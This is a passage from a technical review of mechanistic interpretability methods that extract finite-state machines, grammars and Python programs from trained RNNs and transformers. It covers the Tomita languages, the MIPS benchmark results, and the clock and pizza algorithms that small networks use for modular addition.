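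The Tomita machines have at most five states, so Weiss and colleagues also tested larger ones. They generated random languages over a three-letter alphabet, each with a smallest machine of ten states, trained a GRU on each language, and limited each extraction to 30 seconds. If time ran out, they kept the last machine L\* had proposed.

| Units per layer | States in the three extracted machines | Runs that reached the time limit |
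|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11, 11, 155 | 3 of 3 |
| 100 | 11, 10, 11 | 0 of 3 |
| 500 | 10, 10, 10 | 3 of 3 |

The machines agreed with their networks on an average of at least 99.8% of strings at every length tested, up to 1,000 symbols. The machines with 11 or 155 states describe the language incorrectly, but their extra states reflect real quirks of the networks. In a wider set of runs that also covered LSTMs, five-state languages and five-letter alphabets, Weiss and colleagues recovered the exact target language in 36 of 54 runs.

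### Networks that only seem perfect

Weiss and colleagues found many networks that scored 100% on their test sets but for which the textbook machine was not the correct extraction. In one experiment, they trained an LSTM on strings of letters and digits in which the digits must appear in order: one or more 1s, then one or more 2s, and so on up to 5, with letters anywhere. For example, a1b2345 is valid. The network scored 100% on 20,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings.

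After 9.5 seconds, L\* proposed the correct machine for this language. The search for counterexamples continued, and 85 seconds later it found that the network accepted "aca11", which contains no 2, 3, 4 or 5. The network also accepted "blw11" but rejected "dnm11", so it hadn't simply learned a looser rule. By the 400-second time limit, the machine had grown to 118 states. It agreed with the network on every training string and on at least 99.9% of random strings at each length tested.

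If the extraction had stopped after ten seconds, the machine would have matched the textbook answer and agreed with the network on all 22,000 strings, but it would not have revealed the network's errors.

Another case is the email network that accepted "25.net", for which random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. Weiss and colleagues describe such cases as "annoyingly frequent" and advise extreme caution with evidence from test sets. The counterexamples may be more useful than the extracted machine to someone auditing a network.

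Their own Tomita results include a small error of this kind. The network for language 6 scored 99.94% on its validation strings, or about four mistakes in roughly 7,100 strings. The extractor still accepted the textbook machine as equivalent to the network, although the two must disagree on those strings.

Wang and colleagues report a much larger gap on language 4, which bans the substring 000. They tested the networks on strings of up to 15 symbols and on strings of 200 symbols, and tested the extracted machines on the 200-symbol strings.

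| Training epochs | Network, short strings | Network, length 200 | Extracted machine, length 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 99% | 0.44% | 0.24% |
| 40 | 100% | 0.97% | 100% |
| 70 | 100% | 0.78% | 100% |

The original table labels these figures as errors, but the accompanying text treats 1.0 as a perfect score. After 70 epochs, the machine is right on every long string and the network is wrong on more than 99% of them, so the two agree on less than 1%. This is probably because small errors in the hidden vector build up over a long string, while the machine returns to an exact state after every symbol.

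Wang and colleagues see this as a benefit, since the machine can replace a network that fails on long inputs. They found that some incorrect machines did better than their networks on long strings. Two networks with nine hidden units scored 100% on short strings from languages 3 and 4, while the machines extracted from them scored 93% and 98%. As the strings grew longer, the networks made more mistakes and the machines made fewer. But nearly all long random strings are invalid in these languages, so a flawed machine can score well by rejecting most of them. If the aim is to understand the network, the machine's better score suggests that it leaves out some of the network's behavior.

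### Different seeds, network types and levels of training

Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network*, examined how much the results depend on the particular network. They trained more than 3,000 small RNNs of four types, each from ten random seeds. Two types were LSTMs and GRUs. The third, the second-order RNN, multiplies the hidden vector by the input instead of adding them, and the fourth approximates it with less computation. They extracted machines with L\* and two clustering methods.

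Training was a major source of variation. On language 6, with six hidden units, the standard deviation of accuracy across seeds was zero for second-order RNNs, 16 percentage points for LSTMs, 24 for GRUs and 26 for the fourth type. Extraction can't recover the right machine from a network that hasn't learned the language, so a single successful run is weak evidence of reliability.

On the Tomita languages, L\* and clustering produced machines of similar accuracy, but L\* sometimes produced far larger ones. For language 5, which needs four states, the largest L\* machines had over 200 states for three of the network types and about 150 for the fourth. Clustering mostly produced machines with fewer than ten states.

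The gap widened when Dave and colleagues stopped training soon after accuracy passed 85%. L\* then failed to produce valid machines for LSTMs and GRUs on languages 3 and 7, and its results on languages 5 and 6 varied widely. Clustering remained fairly stable, especially on second-order RNNs. Dave and colleagues conclude that clustering is the better choice for imperfect networks.

That conclusion depends on the goal. They kept the best of five clusterings for each network according to its accuracy on validation strings, then compared the methods by accuracy on test strings. Both steps favor a machine that corrects the network's mistakes. L\* is designed to reproduce those mistakes, and irregular mistakes can take many states to describe. A perfect copy of a network with 85% accuracy would also score 85%. The experiment therefore shows that clustering is better at recovering the language from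 a half-trained network, but not which method describes that network better.

### Brackets and growing depth

A finite machine can't capture nested brackets of unlimited depth, but Weiss and colleagues tried to extract one from a GRU and an LSTM trained on strings of letters and round brackets nested up to depth 11. Both networks reached 100% accuracy on about 44,700 training strings.

Apart from a few flawed early proposals, each machine that L\* produced recognised balanced brackets up to a fixed depth, and each counterexample raised that limit by one. For example, (()) shows that a limit of 1 is too low, and ((())) shows the same for a limit of 2. The states of such a machine form a chain, with one state for each depth. Opening brackets move up the chain, closing brackets move down it, and letters leave the state unchanged.

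The series reached depth 8 for both networks within 400 seconds. When Weiss and colleagues replaced their search for counterexamples with random sampling, L\* reached only depth 2 for the GRU and depth 3 for the LSTM, because random strings rarely contain deep, balanced brackets. The machine extracted from the GRU with random sampling agreed with the network on 87% of the training strings, compared with 99.98% for the machine from their own method. Clustering with up to 100 clusters didn't give a correct machine for any depth.

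One of the last counterexamples from the GRU was an unbalanced string that the network accepted. The next machine no longer recognised balanced brackets up to any fixed depth. Random sampling didn't find the network's error either.

Grammars with several types of bracket are harder because the number of states grows exponentially with nesting depth. Dave and colleagues trained networks on two, three, six and eight types. GRUs did best on the task, but second-order RNNs gave better machines over a wider range of sizes. When L\* extracted machines from GRUs and the fourth type of network, their accuracy had a standard deviation of 16 to 22 percentage points across seeds, compared with 5 to 15 for clustering. For second-order RNNs, it was 0.5 to 3 points with either method.

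Some machines that L\* extracted from LSTMs and GRUs scored below 50%, worse than guessing. Where the networks were nearly perfect, their own mistakes can't explain this. If a network is right on 99% of strings and the machine on 50%, they can agree on at most 51%. Dave and colleagues observe that L\* depends heavily on its first counterexamples, which is a particular problem with brackets.

The machines from clustering scored better, but they can't be fully correct either, because they had fewer than 50 states. With eight types of bracket, even nesting to depth 2 requires 1 + 8 + 64 = 73 states and a dead state, so these machines must treat some different sequences of open brackets as the same. Their scores then depend on how often the test strings contain those sequences.

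### From a series of machines to a grammar

A person looking at the ladders for depths 1, 2 and 3 can guess how the series continues. Yellin and Weiss (2021), in *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks*, automate this guess. They take the series of machines that L\* produces, look for a rule for building each machine from an earlier one, and convert that rule into a context-free grammar.

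Their building block is a pattern, a small machine with one entry state and one exit state, which may be the same. For round brackets the pattern has two states. An opening bracket leads from the first to the second and a closing bracket leads back, so the first state is both entry and exit. If the dead state is left out, the machine for depth 1 is a single copy of this pattern. The machine for depth 2 has another copy attached at the inner state of the first, and the machine for depth 3 has a third attached at the inner state of the second. A single rule describes the whole series: attach a new copy at the inner state of the last one. As a grammar, it becomes

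D → ε | ( D ) | D D

A balanced string is empty, a balanced string inside a pair of brackets, or two balanced strings in a row. With several types of bracket, the grammar has a separate bracketing rule for each type. Yellin and Weiss also allow each bracket to be any string from a regular language instead of a single symbol, so an opening bracket could be a whole word.

The grammar covers every depth, although the machines it was built from cover only a few, but it may not describe the network. Merrill and Tsilivis cite earlier research in which LSTMs learned to count while simple RNNs and GRUs behaved like finite-state machines. A finite machine with some odd exceptions may therefore describe a GRU more faithfully than the grammar does, and the grammar may describe only the language the researchers meant to teach. For LSTMs, Merrill and Tsilivis suggest extracting machines with counters.

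### Newer networks

Merrill and Tsilivis's method needs only a hidden vector that holds the network's full memory after each symbol, and a decision on each prefix. State-space models, a newer family of networks that also carry a state vector forward, can supply both, so the method should in principle work on them. Transformers have no such vector. *Moving Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes a 2024 method that treats a transformer as a black box, approximates its step-by-step output with a continuous-state machine, and converts that machine into a DFA. Adriaensen and Maene's *Extracting Finite State Machines from Transformers* (2024) also studies the problem.

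Clear internal states again seem to depend on how well the network has learned the language. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) trained transformers on three regular languages and used a simple classifier to predict the correct machine's state from the internal vectors. The transformers learned two of the languages perfectly. On the third, the best transformer predicted 98.3% of symbols correctly, and the vectors for different states were mixed together. An extractor that relies on clusters would struggle with such a network. It is also unclear which regular languages transformers can learn well enough to handle longer strings, and *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) argues that existing theories of what transformers can express don't settle this.

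Larger machines are a further obstacle. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from very large DFAs representing board games and city maps, and found that the transformers did not reconstruct those DFAs. Even a perfect extractor would not recover the right machine from these networks, because they never learned it.

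## Which integer and bit tasks have been turned into Python code?

Michaud and colleagues have extracted correct Python programs from RNNs trained on 32 of 62 integer and bit tasks. The solved tasks include binary addition, running parity and sums of the last few numbers. Their method failed on the running maximum, majority, binary division and addition in any base from 3 to 7. The method is called MIPS, short for mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis. Mechanistic interpretability is research into which algorithm a network's weights carry out.

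A list of states and transitions describes a Tomita language well, because the machine has at most five states. Such a list would be unreadable for most integer tasks. Suppose a network adds each number from 0 to 99 to the one before it. The machine needs at least 100 states, one for each possible previous number, so its transition table has at least 10,000 entries. MIPS searches for a short formula that produces the whole table.

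### Finding a small network

MIPS first trains its own network, an RNN of the form described earlier, with an update function f and an output function g. Both functions are small feed-forward networks whose last layer is linear. Any earlier layers apply ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. A network of depth 1 is therefore linear, which greatly affects the results.

The length n of the hidden vector and the widths and depths of f and g determine the size of the RNN. Michaud and colleagues rank sizes from smallest to largest, first by the depth of g, then by the depth of f, n, the width of g and the width of f. At each size they try, they train five networks from different random seeds. If none of the five gets a whole test batch right, they move about 19% further along the list and try again. When a size works, they search backwards by repeated halving for the smallest size that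 still works. They test only some of the possible sizes, so a smaller network that works may exist.

The networks are often the size one would expect. For example, the smallest network found for outputting the number from k steps earlier has k + 1 hidden numbers, one for the current input and one for each of the k inputs before it.

The smallest network the search finds isn't always simple, however. For the parity of the last two bits, the search settled on a single hidden number, but f needed 229 units. For the parity of the last three bits, it found a network with two hidden numbers and only 5 units in f. The search ranks networks by the number of hidden numbers before the width of f, so it can select a network with hundreds of extra units to save one hidden number.

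A network can have perfect accuracy without producing exact outputs. The network for bitwise OR is linear, and no linear function gives exactly 0, 1 and 1 for inputs with zero, one and two ones. A linear function can give 1/4, 3/4 and 5/4, which round to the right answers. The training loss is ½ log(1 + e²), where e is the error, so an error of 1/4 on every example gives a loss of 0.0303, which matches the loss reported for this network.

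### Simplifying the weights

The same RNN can have many different sets of weights. If the hidden vector h becomes Ah, where A is any invertible matrix, then suitable changes to f and g cancel the effect and every output stays the same. When f is linear, so that f(h, x) = Wh + Vx + b, the new weights are

W′ = AWA⁻¹, V′ = AV, b′ = Ab

and g first multiplies by A⁻¹. Training starts from random weights, so it ends at a random member of this family, usually one that is hard to read. MIPS chooses A so that the weights become as plain as possible. It applies five steps, which the paper calls normalizers, always in the same order:

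1. Whitening rescales the hidden space so that the vectors spread equally in all directions. Its only purpose is to make the next step numerically stable.
2. The Jordan normal form makes W as close to diagonal as it can, so that the hidden numbers mix as little as possible.
3. The Toeplitz step uses the freedom that remains to simplify V, which controls how the input enters the hidden vector.
4. De-biasing removes constant offsets that have no effect on later steps and moves them into g.
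5. Quantization rounds any weight that lies within 0.01 of a whole number.

The second step suits tasks that recall earlier inputs. A network that stores the last five numbers can move each one along by one place at every step. No choice of A makes this shift diagonal, but it fits the Jordan form, which allows ones just above the diagonal. However, the Jordan form changes abruptly when the weights change slightly. If one entry of a two-by-two shift matrix is 0.001 instead of 0, the matrix can be made diagonal, so its normal form looks completely different. Learned weights always contain such small errors, so MIPS uses a generous tolerance for treating entries as zero. Liao's master's thesis, *Automated Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2024), reports that Liao designed these normalizers and wrote 14 of the 62 tasks.

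Michaud and colleagues show the effect of the normalizers on a network that adds the last five numbers. With the normalizers, the extracted program has five variables that hold the last five inputs. At each step, each value shifts to the next variable, and the program outputs the sum of the five. Without the normalizers, the variables start at 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0, and one of the updates is b − c − d − e + x + 480, where x is the new input.

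The second program is also correct. Given a single 1 followed by zeros, it outputs 1 five times and then only zeros, as a sum of the last five numbers should. Because all its updates are linear and it outputs 0 when every input is 0, this one test proves it correct for all inputs. But few readers would guess the rule from the code.

### From hidden vectors to integers and bits

A trained network's hidden values are decimals, and MIPS has to determine which integers they represent. Michaud and colleagues call this step an integer autoencoder because it compresses each hidden vector into integers from which the vector can be rebuilt.

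Their example has one hidden number, which takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between pairs of values are 1.5, 3.0, 4.5 and 6.0. Euclid's algorithm finds the largest number that divides them all. Dividing 4.5 by 3.0 leaves a remainder of 1.5, and dividing 3.0 by 1.5 leaves nothing, so the spacing is 1.5. Each value then has the form

h = 1.5k + 0.2

with k = 1, 2, 4 and 5. The value for k = 3, which would be 4.7, never occurred in the data, but the method doesn't need it.

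The numbering could start anywhere. With an offset of 1.7 instead of 0.2, the same four values would have k = 0, 1, 3 and 4. The numbering could also run downwards. These arbitrary choices explain some odd constants in the extracted code. For example, the program for a running total starts at 884, subtracts each input, and outputs 884 minus the result.

With two hidden numbers, the points form a slanted grid in the plane. Any two steps between grid points span a parallelogram whose area is a whole multiple of the smallest grid cell's area. MIPS applies Euclid's algorithm to these areas, carrying out the same subtractions on the vectors, until it has two vectors that span a smallest cell. It then looks for the shortest such pair. The same method works in higher dimensions, with volumes in place of areas. When f is linear, the grid vectors can be found faster, because an input moves the hidden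 vector by V when it arrives, by WV one step later, by W²V after that, and so on. For a sum of the last two numbers, only V and WV are far from zero, so those are the two grid vectors.

Real hidden values never fit a grid perfectly, so the remainder in Euclid's algorithm never reaches zero. MIPS stops when the remainder falls below a threshold. It tries many thresholds, each with different portions of the data, and keeps the grid that gives the shortest description of the hidden vectors, counting both the size of the integers and the remaining errors.

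MIPS handles bits differently. If the hidden vectors form 2, 4 or 8 clusters, it can label them with one, two or three bits. The clusters sometimes lie at the corners of a parallelogram or box, but sometimes their positions look random. MIPS therefore ignores the geometry, tries every way of assigning the labels, and keeps the one that leads to the shortest program. Four clusters allow 24 assignments, eight allow 40,320, and sixteen would allow about 21 trillion.

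### From tables to formulas

Once every hidden vector has a label, f and g become lookup tables, and MIPS searches for formulas that reproduce them.

For bits, MIPS can always write a formula by listing every combination of inputs that gives 1 and joining them with "or". If the order of the inputs doesn't matter, it also tries a formula based on how many of them are 1, and keeps the shorter one. The result isn't always as short as it could be. One task multiplies two bit strings position by position and tracks the parity of the products. If a is the old parity and b and c are the new bits, a person would write "a xor (b and c)". MIPS returned an equivalent formula with four cases joined by "or".

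Bitwise AND, like other bitwise operations, needs no memory, but the program extracted for it has two state variables. When exactly one of the current bits is 1, the first variable depends on the previous state. The output is still correct, because the second variable is then 0 and the program outputs 1 only if both variables are 1. This unneeded memory may come from the network itself, where earlier inputs can shift the hidden value slightly without changing the rounded answer.

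For integers, MIPS first tries a linear formula with whole-number coefficients. If that fails, it uses a brute-force solver that combines variables and constants with addition, subtraction, multiplication, remainder and a few operations on single numbers, such as absolute value. The solver tries every formula of up to six symbols and checks each on 100 data points. For the running sum modulo 3, it found (a + b) % 3, where % gives the remainder. This formula has five symbols (two variables, one constant and two operations). The operations don't include sines or cosines, so MIPS couldn't express the trigonometric algorithm that some other networks learn for modular addition.

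If the solver finds nothing, MIPS inserts the formula "a" and returns the program anyway. It therefore always produces Python code, and the code must be tested to find out whether it is right.

### The extracted adder

The best-known result is the program for binary addition. The hidden vectors of this network form four clusters, which MIPS labels with two bits. One is the output and the other is the carry. With clearer names for the variables, the program is:

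```
def add(s, t):
    out, carry = 0, 0
    result = []
    for i in range(10):
        new_out = carry ^ s[i] ^ t[i]
        new_carry = carry + s[i] + t[i] > 1
        out, carry = new_out, new_carry
        result.append(out)
    return result
```

The symbol ^ stands for exclusive or, so the output bit is 1 if an odd number of the three bits are 1. The new carry is 1 if at least two of them are. Engineers call this procedure a ripple-carry adder because a carry can pass through every position in the number, one at a time.

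To add 5 and 7, the program reads 0101 and 0111 from the lowest bit up:

| Position | Bit of 5 | Bit of 7 | Carry in | Output | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Read from the bottom up, the output column is 1100, or 12. The remaining six positions contain only zeros.

Michaud and colleagues also proved that the program is correct. They translated it by hand into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. The programmer states what must be true before and after the code runs and what stays true during each loop, and Dafny checks that the code meets these conditions. The important condition here is that a position produces a carry when both input bits are 1, or when exactly one is 1 and the output bit is 0. Using this condition, Dafny could confirm that the program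 always gives the same result as Dafny's built-in addition of 10-bit numbers.

The theorem covers only numbers of exactly ten bits, with any carry out of the last position dropped, although the paper describes the proof as covering any binary numbers. A computer could quickly test all 1,048,576 pairs of such numbers, so the proof is useful mainly because it shows that extracted code can go through a theorem prover at all. The proof also applies only to the program, and the evidence that the network is correct is still a perfect score on a sample.

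Michaud and colleagues wanted to automate the manual work in this proof, and language models have since made that more realistic. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, 2025) reports that the models' success rate on Dafny verification problems rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. Someone would still have to state formally what the program should do, which is easy for addition and much harder for a task without a known answer.

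### Results on the 62 tasks

Each task is to turn one or two lists of 10 or 20 numbers into a new list. MIPS counts as solving a task only if its program is correct on every test example.

| Family | Solved | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers digit by digit | 1 of 6 | Base 2 | Bases 3 to 7 |
| Bitwise logic | 4 of 4 | Xor, or, and, not | – |
| Parity | 5 of 7 | Last 2 bits, last 3 bits, all ones so far, all zeros so far, products of two strings | Last 4 bits, number of bits seen |
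| Sums | 7 of 7 | Running total, last 2 to last 7 numbers | – |
| Recall | 7 of 7 | Current number, 1 to 5 steps back, bit shift | – |
| Comparing recent numbers | 4 of 5 | Equality, difference, absolute difference, absolute value | Difference of absolute values |
| Running sum modulo m | 1 of 6 | m = 3 | m = 4 to 8 |
| Simulated motion | 3 of 4 | Free body, gravity, spring | Magnetic field |
| Minimum and maximum so far | 0 of 2 | – | Both |
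| Majority | 0 of 3 | – | Two, three or four possible values |
| Binary division | 0 of 3 | – | By 3, 5 and 7 |
| Patterns | 0 of 4 | – | Balanced parentheses, palindromes, last 3 or 4 bits alternating |
| Properties of numbers | 0 of 3 | – | Even or odd, count of even numbers, perfect squares |
| Image dithering | 0 of 1 | – | Converting 4-bit brightness to 1 bit |

In the motion tasks, the input is a force and the output is an object's position. For a free body, the textbook rule is to add the force to the velocity and then the velocity to the position. The extracted program follows this rule, but its updates look unrelated to physics because it encodes velocity and position differently. Its two variables start at 82 and 393. The velocity is 82 minus the first variable, and the previous position is the second variable minus 393.

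Michaud and colleagues list which part of MIPS handles each task. By a count from that list, MIPS solved 17 of the 18 tasks handled by linear formulas, 10 of the 15 handled by Boolean formulas, and only 5 of the 27 handled by the brute-force search for integer formulas. It was not expected to solve the remaining two tasks, palindromes and dithering.

MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks overall, but its success rate differs even more sharply by network size. It solved 21 of the 23 tasks for which the search found a network with both f and g linear, and 11 of the 39 for which at least one of them needed a ReLU layer.

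### Why the other thirty failed

The paper names two main causes of failure, one of which is noise and non-linearity in the hidden space. In the task of computing the difference of absolute values, the hidden vectors are close to a grid, but some fall nearest to the wrong point, so the lookup table has the wrong integer in a few places. A person could still see the intended formula in the table, but a solver that requires an exact fit rejects it. Michaud and colleagues suggest training on a smaller range of numbers and say that many of the failures were narrow.

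Their other cause is continuous computation. MIPS assumes that the hidden vectors stand for bits or integers, but an RNN can also store information in fractions, as it does in the majority tasks. With two possible values, the smallest majority network has one hidden number and a linear g, so its answer is that number rescaled and rounded. The same number must also record how far ahead the leading value is, because later inputs could change the answer. The network can only store this lead in the fractional part that rounding removes. The network for balanced parentheses also has one hidden number and a linear g, so it probably has to store the depth in the same way.

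A network that computes the parity of the last two bits is similarly constrained if it has a single hidden number, which must hold both the answer and the latest bit. MIPS solved this task, most likely because it has only four cases. Two bits can label four clusters wherever they lie, but a majority network must distinguish many more cases, which may not be evenly spaced.

The number of states a task requires explains little about which tasks MIPS solved. It solved the task of adding the last seven numbers, for which a network must distinguish ten million cases even if each number has only ten possible values. It failed on counting the bits seen so far modulo 2, which needs only two states because the correct output alternates between 1 and 0 whatever the input is. The network for that task was linear and as small as possible, and its reported loss was zero. Noise and continuous computation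 don't explain this failure, and the paper gives no other reason.

For several other failures, the limits of the formula search are a likely cause, although Michaud and colleagues don't discuss them one by one:

- Adding in base 3 needs the same single carry bit as adding in base 2. But the digit formula, (b + c + d) % 3, has seven symbols, one more than the solver allows. Binary addition avoids the limit because its formulas are Boolean.
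- The running maximum needs only one integer, and its network has one hidden number and almost no error. The usual formula for the larger of two numbers is (a + b + |a − b|)/2, which has ten symbols and uses division, an operation the solver lacks.
- The parity of the last four bits needs 16 states. If these appear as 16 clusters, MIPS would have to compare 21 trillion ways of labelling them.

The limit on length can't explain the results for running sums modulo m, because (a + b) % 4 is no longer than (a + b) % 3, but the networks differ. For m = 3, the smallest network has a single hidden number and a linear g, so the hidden values must be evenly spaced like the outputs 0, 1 and 2. The search needed two hidden numbers for m = 4 and 67 for m = 8. With more than one hidden number, a linear g fixes the spacing in only one direction. The states may lie anywhere in the other directions, which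 makes a regular grid less likely.

### How the choice of tasks affects the score

Michaud and colleagues wrote the task list by hand. They wanted varied tasks that an RNN could in principle solve, and favored ones involving majority, minimum, maximum and absolute value because they expected a network with ReLU layers to learn these easily. The networks did learn them, but MIPS turned only two of them, both absolute-value tasks, into code.

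The paper excludes tasks that no RNN learned perfectly and doesn't report how many there were, so we can't tell from the score how often someone could train an RNN on a new task and extract a correct program from it.

The results for each family of tasks are more informative than the total score, because similar tasks can raise or lower the total together. Michaud and colleagues kept at most six from any group of near-identical tasks, which still left six bases for addition, six moduli and six sums of recent numbers. The bit shift is the same task as recalling the previous number, with bits in place of integers. Without the 14 sum and recall tasks, all of which MIPS solved, the score would be 18 out of 48. If the five harder bases and the five larger moduli were removed instead, it would be 32 out of 52.

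All the lists have a fixed length, and the generated programs loop over exactly 10 or 20 positions. The benchmark so far gives no evidence of length generalization, though many of the programs would clearly work on longer lists if someone changed the loop count.

### The comparison with GPT-4 Turbo, and what came later

In January 2024, Michaud and colleagues gave the same tasks to GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest language model. They showed it an input list and an output list of ten numbers each, and asked for a formula that turns the inputs into the outputs, then for Python code. It solved 30 tasks in at least one of three attempts.

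| | GPT-4 Turbo solved it | GPT-4 Turbo failed |
|---|---|---|
| MIPS solved it | 19 | 13 |
| MIPS failed | 11 | 19 |

The 13 tasks that only MIPS solved include binary addition, running parity and the three motion tasks. The 11 that only GPT-4 Turbo solved include the running minimum and maximum, palindromes and division by 3. GPT-4 Turbo's results suggest some luck, since it solved addition in base 6 but in no other base, and the sums of the last four to seven numbers but not of the last two or three.

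The two methods also received very different amounts of evidence. GPT-4 Turbo received ten positions of one example, which can fit several rules, while each RNN was trained on at least 41 million example lists, counting repeats. Michaud and colleagues say the benchmark can't show that MIPS is better than a language model. They wanted to know only whether MIPS could solve some tasks that the model could not, and in January 2024 it could. There appears to be no published rerun with a newer model, so the figure of 30 covers only GPT-4 Turbo at that time, with one prompt.

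*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a successor to MIPS, extracts Python from a transformer designed for the purpose. Every internal value is a separate number, so there is no slanted grid to decode. Each attention head learns to copy one value from one position, and each small MLP combines two values. Training gradually turns soft choices between values into definite ones. The extractor then identifies what each head copies and searches for a formula for each MLP.

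Zhang and colleagues took most of their tasks from the MIPS list. Their programs are also perfect on most of the shared tasks, though they took the MIPS scores from the 2024 paper instead of rerunning MIPS. They left out tasks whose rules don't fit a fixed-size formula built from general operators, such as palindromes. They added five tasks with continuous values, including a moving average and a damped oscillator, and report small errors on all five. MIPS can't handle these tasks because it expects bits or integers. Their reported tasks don't include majority, Michaud and colleagues' example of continuous computation.

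## How far has modular addition been turned into programs?

Researchers have worked out, largely by hand, how small networks compute a + b mod p, and the procedure fits in about a dozen lines of Python. It uses sines and cosines, unlike the one-line solution a programmer would write. Researchers still disagree about whether all such networks follow the same procedure.

This task always has two inputs, unlike the running sums on which Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS.

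### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo p = 113, using 30% of the 12,769 input pairs. The network soon got every training pair right but failed on the others until about epoch 10,000, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump in accuracy "grokking".

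The trained network adds the way a clock does. It places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. The whole number k, called the frequency, is the number of times the sequence 0, 1, 2, … winds around the circle before it returns to its start after p steps. Because p steps always lead back to the start, adding two angles gives the sum modulo p. The network does this in four steps:

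1. The embedding, which turns each input into a vector, gives cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. Attention and the MLP combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. For each possible answer c, the output layer computes a score:
   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)
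4. The network adds up these scores over several frequencies and outputs the c with the highest total.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when its angle is a whole number of turns. If p is prime, that happens only when c is the correct answer.

Take p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4, so the answer is 2. With k = 1, each step is 51.4°. The number 5 lies at (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 lies at (−0.90, −0.43). Step 2 gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22 for the cosine and, in the same way, 0.97 for the sine. The point (−0.22, 0.97) is exactly where 2 lies on the circle. The scores for all seven answers are:

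| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

Any one frequency is enough to pick the right answer, but extra frequencies widen the gap between its score and those of the wrong answers. This matters more for large p. With p = 113 and one frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.998, so a tiny error could change the result. Nanda and colleagues found that their network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6.

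### What happens when parts are removed

The formula explains 95% of the variation in the network's scores. A good fit doesn't prove that the network uses these waves, so Nanda and colleagues edited the network and measured its loss, an error measure that also reflects the network's confidence. A network that gave all 113 answers equal probability would have a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
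|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 MLP neurons with formulas in one frequency each | 0.00000025 |
| Replace the scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines | 0.00000005 |
| Remove everything but the five frequencies from the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP's output that carry the five sines and cosines | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

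Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also raised the loss sharply, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Three of the edits slightly improved the network, which suggests that the parts they removed were mostly noise.

These tests show that the MLP's output contains the products in step 2, but Nanda and colleagues didn't work out how the neurons produce them. The neurons apply ReLU to weighted sums, so they can't multiply two inputs directly. Nanda and colleagues also say that the analysis took a lot of manual effort.

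### The pizza algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this procedure the clock and found a second one that doesn't need multiplication. They trained transformers with p = 59, including some with constant attention, which gives both inputs the same fixed weight. Such a network can only average the two embeddings before the MLP:

½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

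The average lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre at half the angle of the sum. The network then has to double that angle. It can do so with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. The score for answer c becomes

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. If they are nearly opposite each other on the circle, their average is close to the centre and the factor is close to zero. The name comes from how averages with the same answer fall into a pair of opposite slices.

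With p = 7, four pairs that add up to 2 show the effect. The clock gives the right answer a score of 1 at every frequency, whichever pair the network receives. The pizza gives:

| Pair | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 + 4 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 1.75 |
| 0 + 2 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 1.75 |
| 6 + 3 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 1.75 |

Each frequency is weak on different input pairs, so combining frequencies compensates for the weaknesses of each. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network's embedding, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, with errors concentrated at particular values of a − b. In a clock network, accuracy after the same edit didn't depend on a − b.

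"The Clock and the Pizza" uses two measures to tell the algorithms apart. Gradient symmetricity compares how small changes to the two input embeddings affect an output of the network. It should be close to 100% for a pizza network, which averages the embeddings and so treats them alike, and is generally lower for a clock network, which multiplies them. Distance irrelevance is the spread in the correct answer's output among pairs with the same a − b, divided by the spread across all pairs. A low value suggests a pizza. The example pizza network had a gradient symmetricity of 99% and a distance irrelevance of 0.17, compared with 33% and 0.85 for the clock network.

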